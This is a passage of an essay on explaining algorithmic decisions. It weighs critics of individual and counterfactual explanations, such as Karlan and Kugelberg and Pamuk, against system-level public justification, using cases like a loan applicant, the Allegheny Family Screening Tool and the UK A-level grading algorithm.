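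An expert can also ask more precise questions than an applicant. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They show that requiring a model simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if the best possible model is complex enough and the lender's aims do not differ too much from the regulator's. The regulator does better to allow a complex model and target the audit at areas where their interests diverge, such as racial disparities. In their data on consumer lending, complex models with targeted audits outperformed simple, transparent ones.

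General-purpose explanations are less useful to a regulator worried about recent immigrants because they describe how a model behaves on average. The linear surrogate, for example, is right about most applicants but wrong about those whose only drawback is a short credit history, the group that matters most to her.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) take the objection further in *No right to an explanation*. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular official decision, a right based on the idea that citizens must be able to accept the reasons for public decisions, and a right to a general account of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of social and scientific policy.

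They concede that an explanation is sometimes necessary, for instance when nothing else would reveal that a decision was unjustified. If a clerk entered the wrong debt and credit history for the loan applicant, an audit of the model would find nothing wrong, because the model processes the false record the same way it processes everyone else's. The applicant is the person best placed to notice the error, but she has no reason to look for it unless the lender tells her what information it relied on.

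Karlan and Kugelberg think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. They may be rare, but they are hard to count, because mistakes that only an explanation would reveal go unnoticed when nobody explains the decisions. A lender could also meet much of the need cheaply by showing applicants their data and the main reasons for a refusal. If Karlan and Kugelberg are right, experts can do most of the scrutiny, but an applicant must still understand enough to recognise a mistake about herself.

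In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk doubts that citizens can safely leave even the rest to experts. Officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they hire specialists, sometimes from the company that built the system. These specialists then decide what to tell everyone else, and voters have no control over them.

Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A Pennsylvania county uses it to score the risk that a child will be maltreated, and staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate. The county has been unusually open about the tool, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations, but experts disagree about whether the tool is biased. One commissioned study found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found disparities that shrank only because staff mistrusted the scores. Others say the tool discriminates against poor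 families. Pamuk objects that county officials never justified their choices in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

### Who chooses the advice?

Pamuk also criticises explanations addressed to the people affected by a decision, especially counterfactuals. She agrees that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to reach their goals. But it does not include the full reasons for the decision or show whether the procedure is reliable, so people can follow or ignore the advice but cannot evaluate it. Those who choose the advice also gain power over the people who receive it.

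The loan applicant would be approved if she had a longer credit history and either lower debt (a score of 0.20) or a higher income (0.40). A program that looks for the safest approval will report the pair with lower debt. One that looks for the smallest sufficient change in her score will report the pair with higher income. She might have to choose between selling her car and working in the evenings when she should be looking after her children. The program has no information about this, and if it reports only one pair, she won't know that she has a choice.

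The lender might also prefer one pair for its own reasons, and she would have no way to tell. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) likewise warns that people need to understand the subjective choices behind these methods to use them well.

Pamuk accepts that a complete set of counterfactuals would not have this problem. The lender can easily list both pairs and let the applicant choose between them. But if its model considered thirty drawbacks, there would be 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to test, and somebody would have to decide which of the successful ones to mention.

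Even a full list would leave her dependent in another way, because it wouldn't explain why the lender requires a longer credit history. Both pairs include one, so she might spend years building it without learning the reason. In Speith and colleagues' terms, she could intervene but not assess.

The stakes are higher when a government gives the advice. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system telling parents what they must do to keep their child, such as getting mental health treatment or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human officials make similar demands, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice reinforce its patterns, which makes the system harder to reform.

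A defender of counterfactuals can answer that people are better off with such advice than with no explanation, and Pamuk doesn't deny that it gives them something. Her argument shows that helping people get a different result is too narrow an aim. The applicant is dependent because she understands too little, so the argument is not an objection to valuing understanding.

### Justifying a whole system to the public

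Pamuk's alternative is a system-level justification, in which officials explain and defend the choices behind a system in terms the public can follow. She distinguishes five things officials could justify, which the table applies to a hypothetical government lending system.

| What officials could justify | What the public could ask |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why was it right to refuse this applicant? |
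| The rule | Why is a short credit history enough for a refusal? |
| The goal | Why does the system aim for few defaults and not, for example, wider access to credit? |
| The training | What data did the developers use, and how well does the system meet its goal? |
| The effects on society | Which groups get fewer loans, and is that acceptable? |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosures concern individual decisions and rules, but Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on goals, training and social effects, because these involve choices that people made and can answer for. Pamuk argues that officials should appeal to political values such as fairness, and that the public should be able to reject their case and penalise them. These demands go further than Lazar's standards, which Pamuk describes as mainly procedural.

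She illustrates the difference with the A-level grades that the UK government assigned when the pandemic stopped students from taking the exams. An algorithm calculated the grades from each school's past results and how its students ranked. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Such a student might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher class ranking, which would have put the burden on the students the system treated worst.

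The government instead had to explain that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could then trace the unfair grades to particular choices and to the officials who made them. Two senior officials left their posts after public protests, although Pamuk says that the algorithm had broken no law and met Lazar's criteria. She says the government's explanations set off the protests, but the grades would have angered many students anyway, so it is hard to say how much the explanations added to the anger.

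Pamuk's other case is a 2025 US policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoking the visas of students it flagged. A student could learn from a counterfactual which phrases to avoid. That would discourage students from speaking freely, without showing whether the policy was justified. To judge that, the public would need to know how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many wrongful revocations the government would accept to catch one real supporter.

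A system-level justification cannot replace an individual explanation. The loan applicant would not learn from it that a clerk had mistyped her debt. Officials might also claim an attractive goal that their system does not serve, so somebody has to check the justification against the system. Pamuk allows justifications to draw on technical explanations, and she accepts that justifications will achieve little unless the public is engaged and has effective ways to penalise officials.

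### Who still has to understand what

The critics' proposals all require someone to understand something. They differ in whether anyone has to understand why a system made its decisions.

| Proposal | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes (Krishnan, Taylor) | Regulators and other investigators | How the results differ between groups |
| Rely on tested systems (London, Durán and Jongsma) | Researchers and doctors | The evidence that a system is reliable |
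| Act on people's behalf (Edwards and Veale, Blattner and colleagues) | Regulators, courts and agencies | How the system behaves where it could do harm |
| Justify the system (Pamuk) | The public | The system's goals, design choices and effects |
| Keep AI at a distance (Buijsman) | The person who decides and the person affected | The reasons for the final decision |

Understanding is not central to the proposals to compare outcomes and to rely on tested systems. Their supporters could approve of a system even if nobody knew why it had made a particular decision, as long as its results were good enough. Understanding is still important in the remaining proposals, but different people need it, or they need to understand something other than the model's output. Karlan and Kugelberg fall in between, because they reject a general right to explanations but accept that some injustices would go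 unnoticed without one.

Even the critics who care most about outcomes don't give a reason to define explainability differently. London could agree that a system is explainable only if people can understand its decisions, and still hold that doctors can often manage without explainability. His argument is about how much of a system's accuracy to give up for explanations, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the understanding-based and accuracy-based accounts over what an explanation has to do.

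The value of explanations depends partly on whether they matter only for their results. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that officials respect people's agency by giving them adequate reasons, and that government agencies compromise this ideal when they rely on predictions nobody can explain. On this view, a welfare agency would owe a claimant an explanation even if its decisions were always correct.

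This argument is more persuasive for some decisions than for others. Patients and doctors want the same outcome, as Lazar notes, but a lender can profit from a refusal that is bad for the applicant. The applicant therefore has more reason than a patient to ask for an explanation, and to want someone other than the lender to check it.
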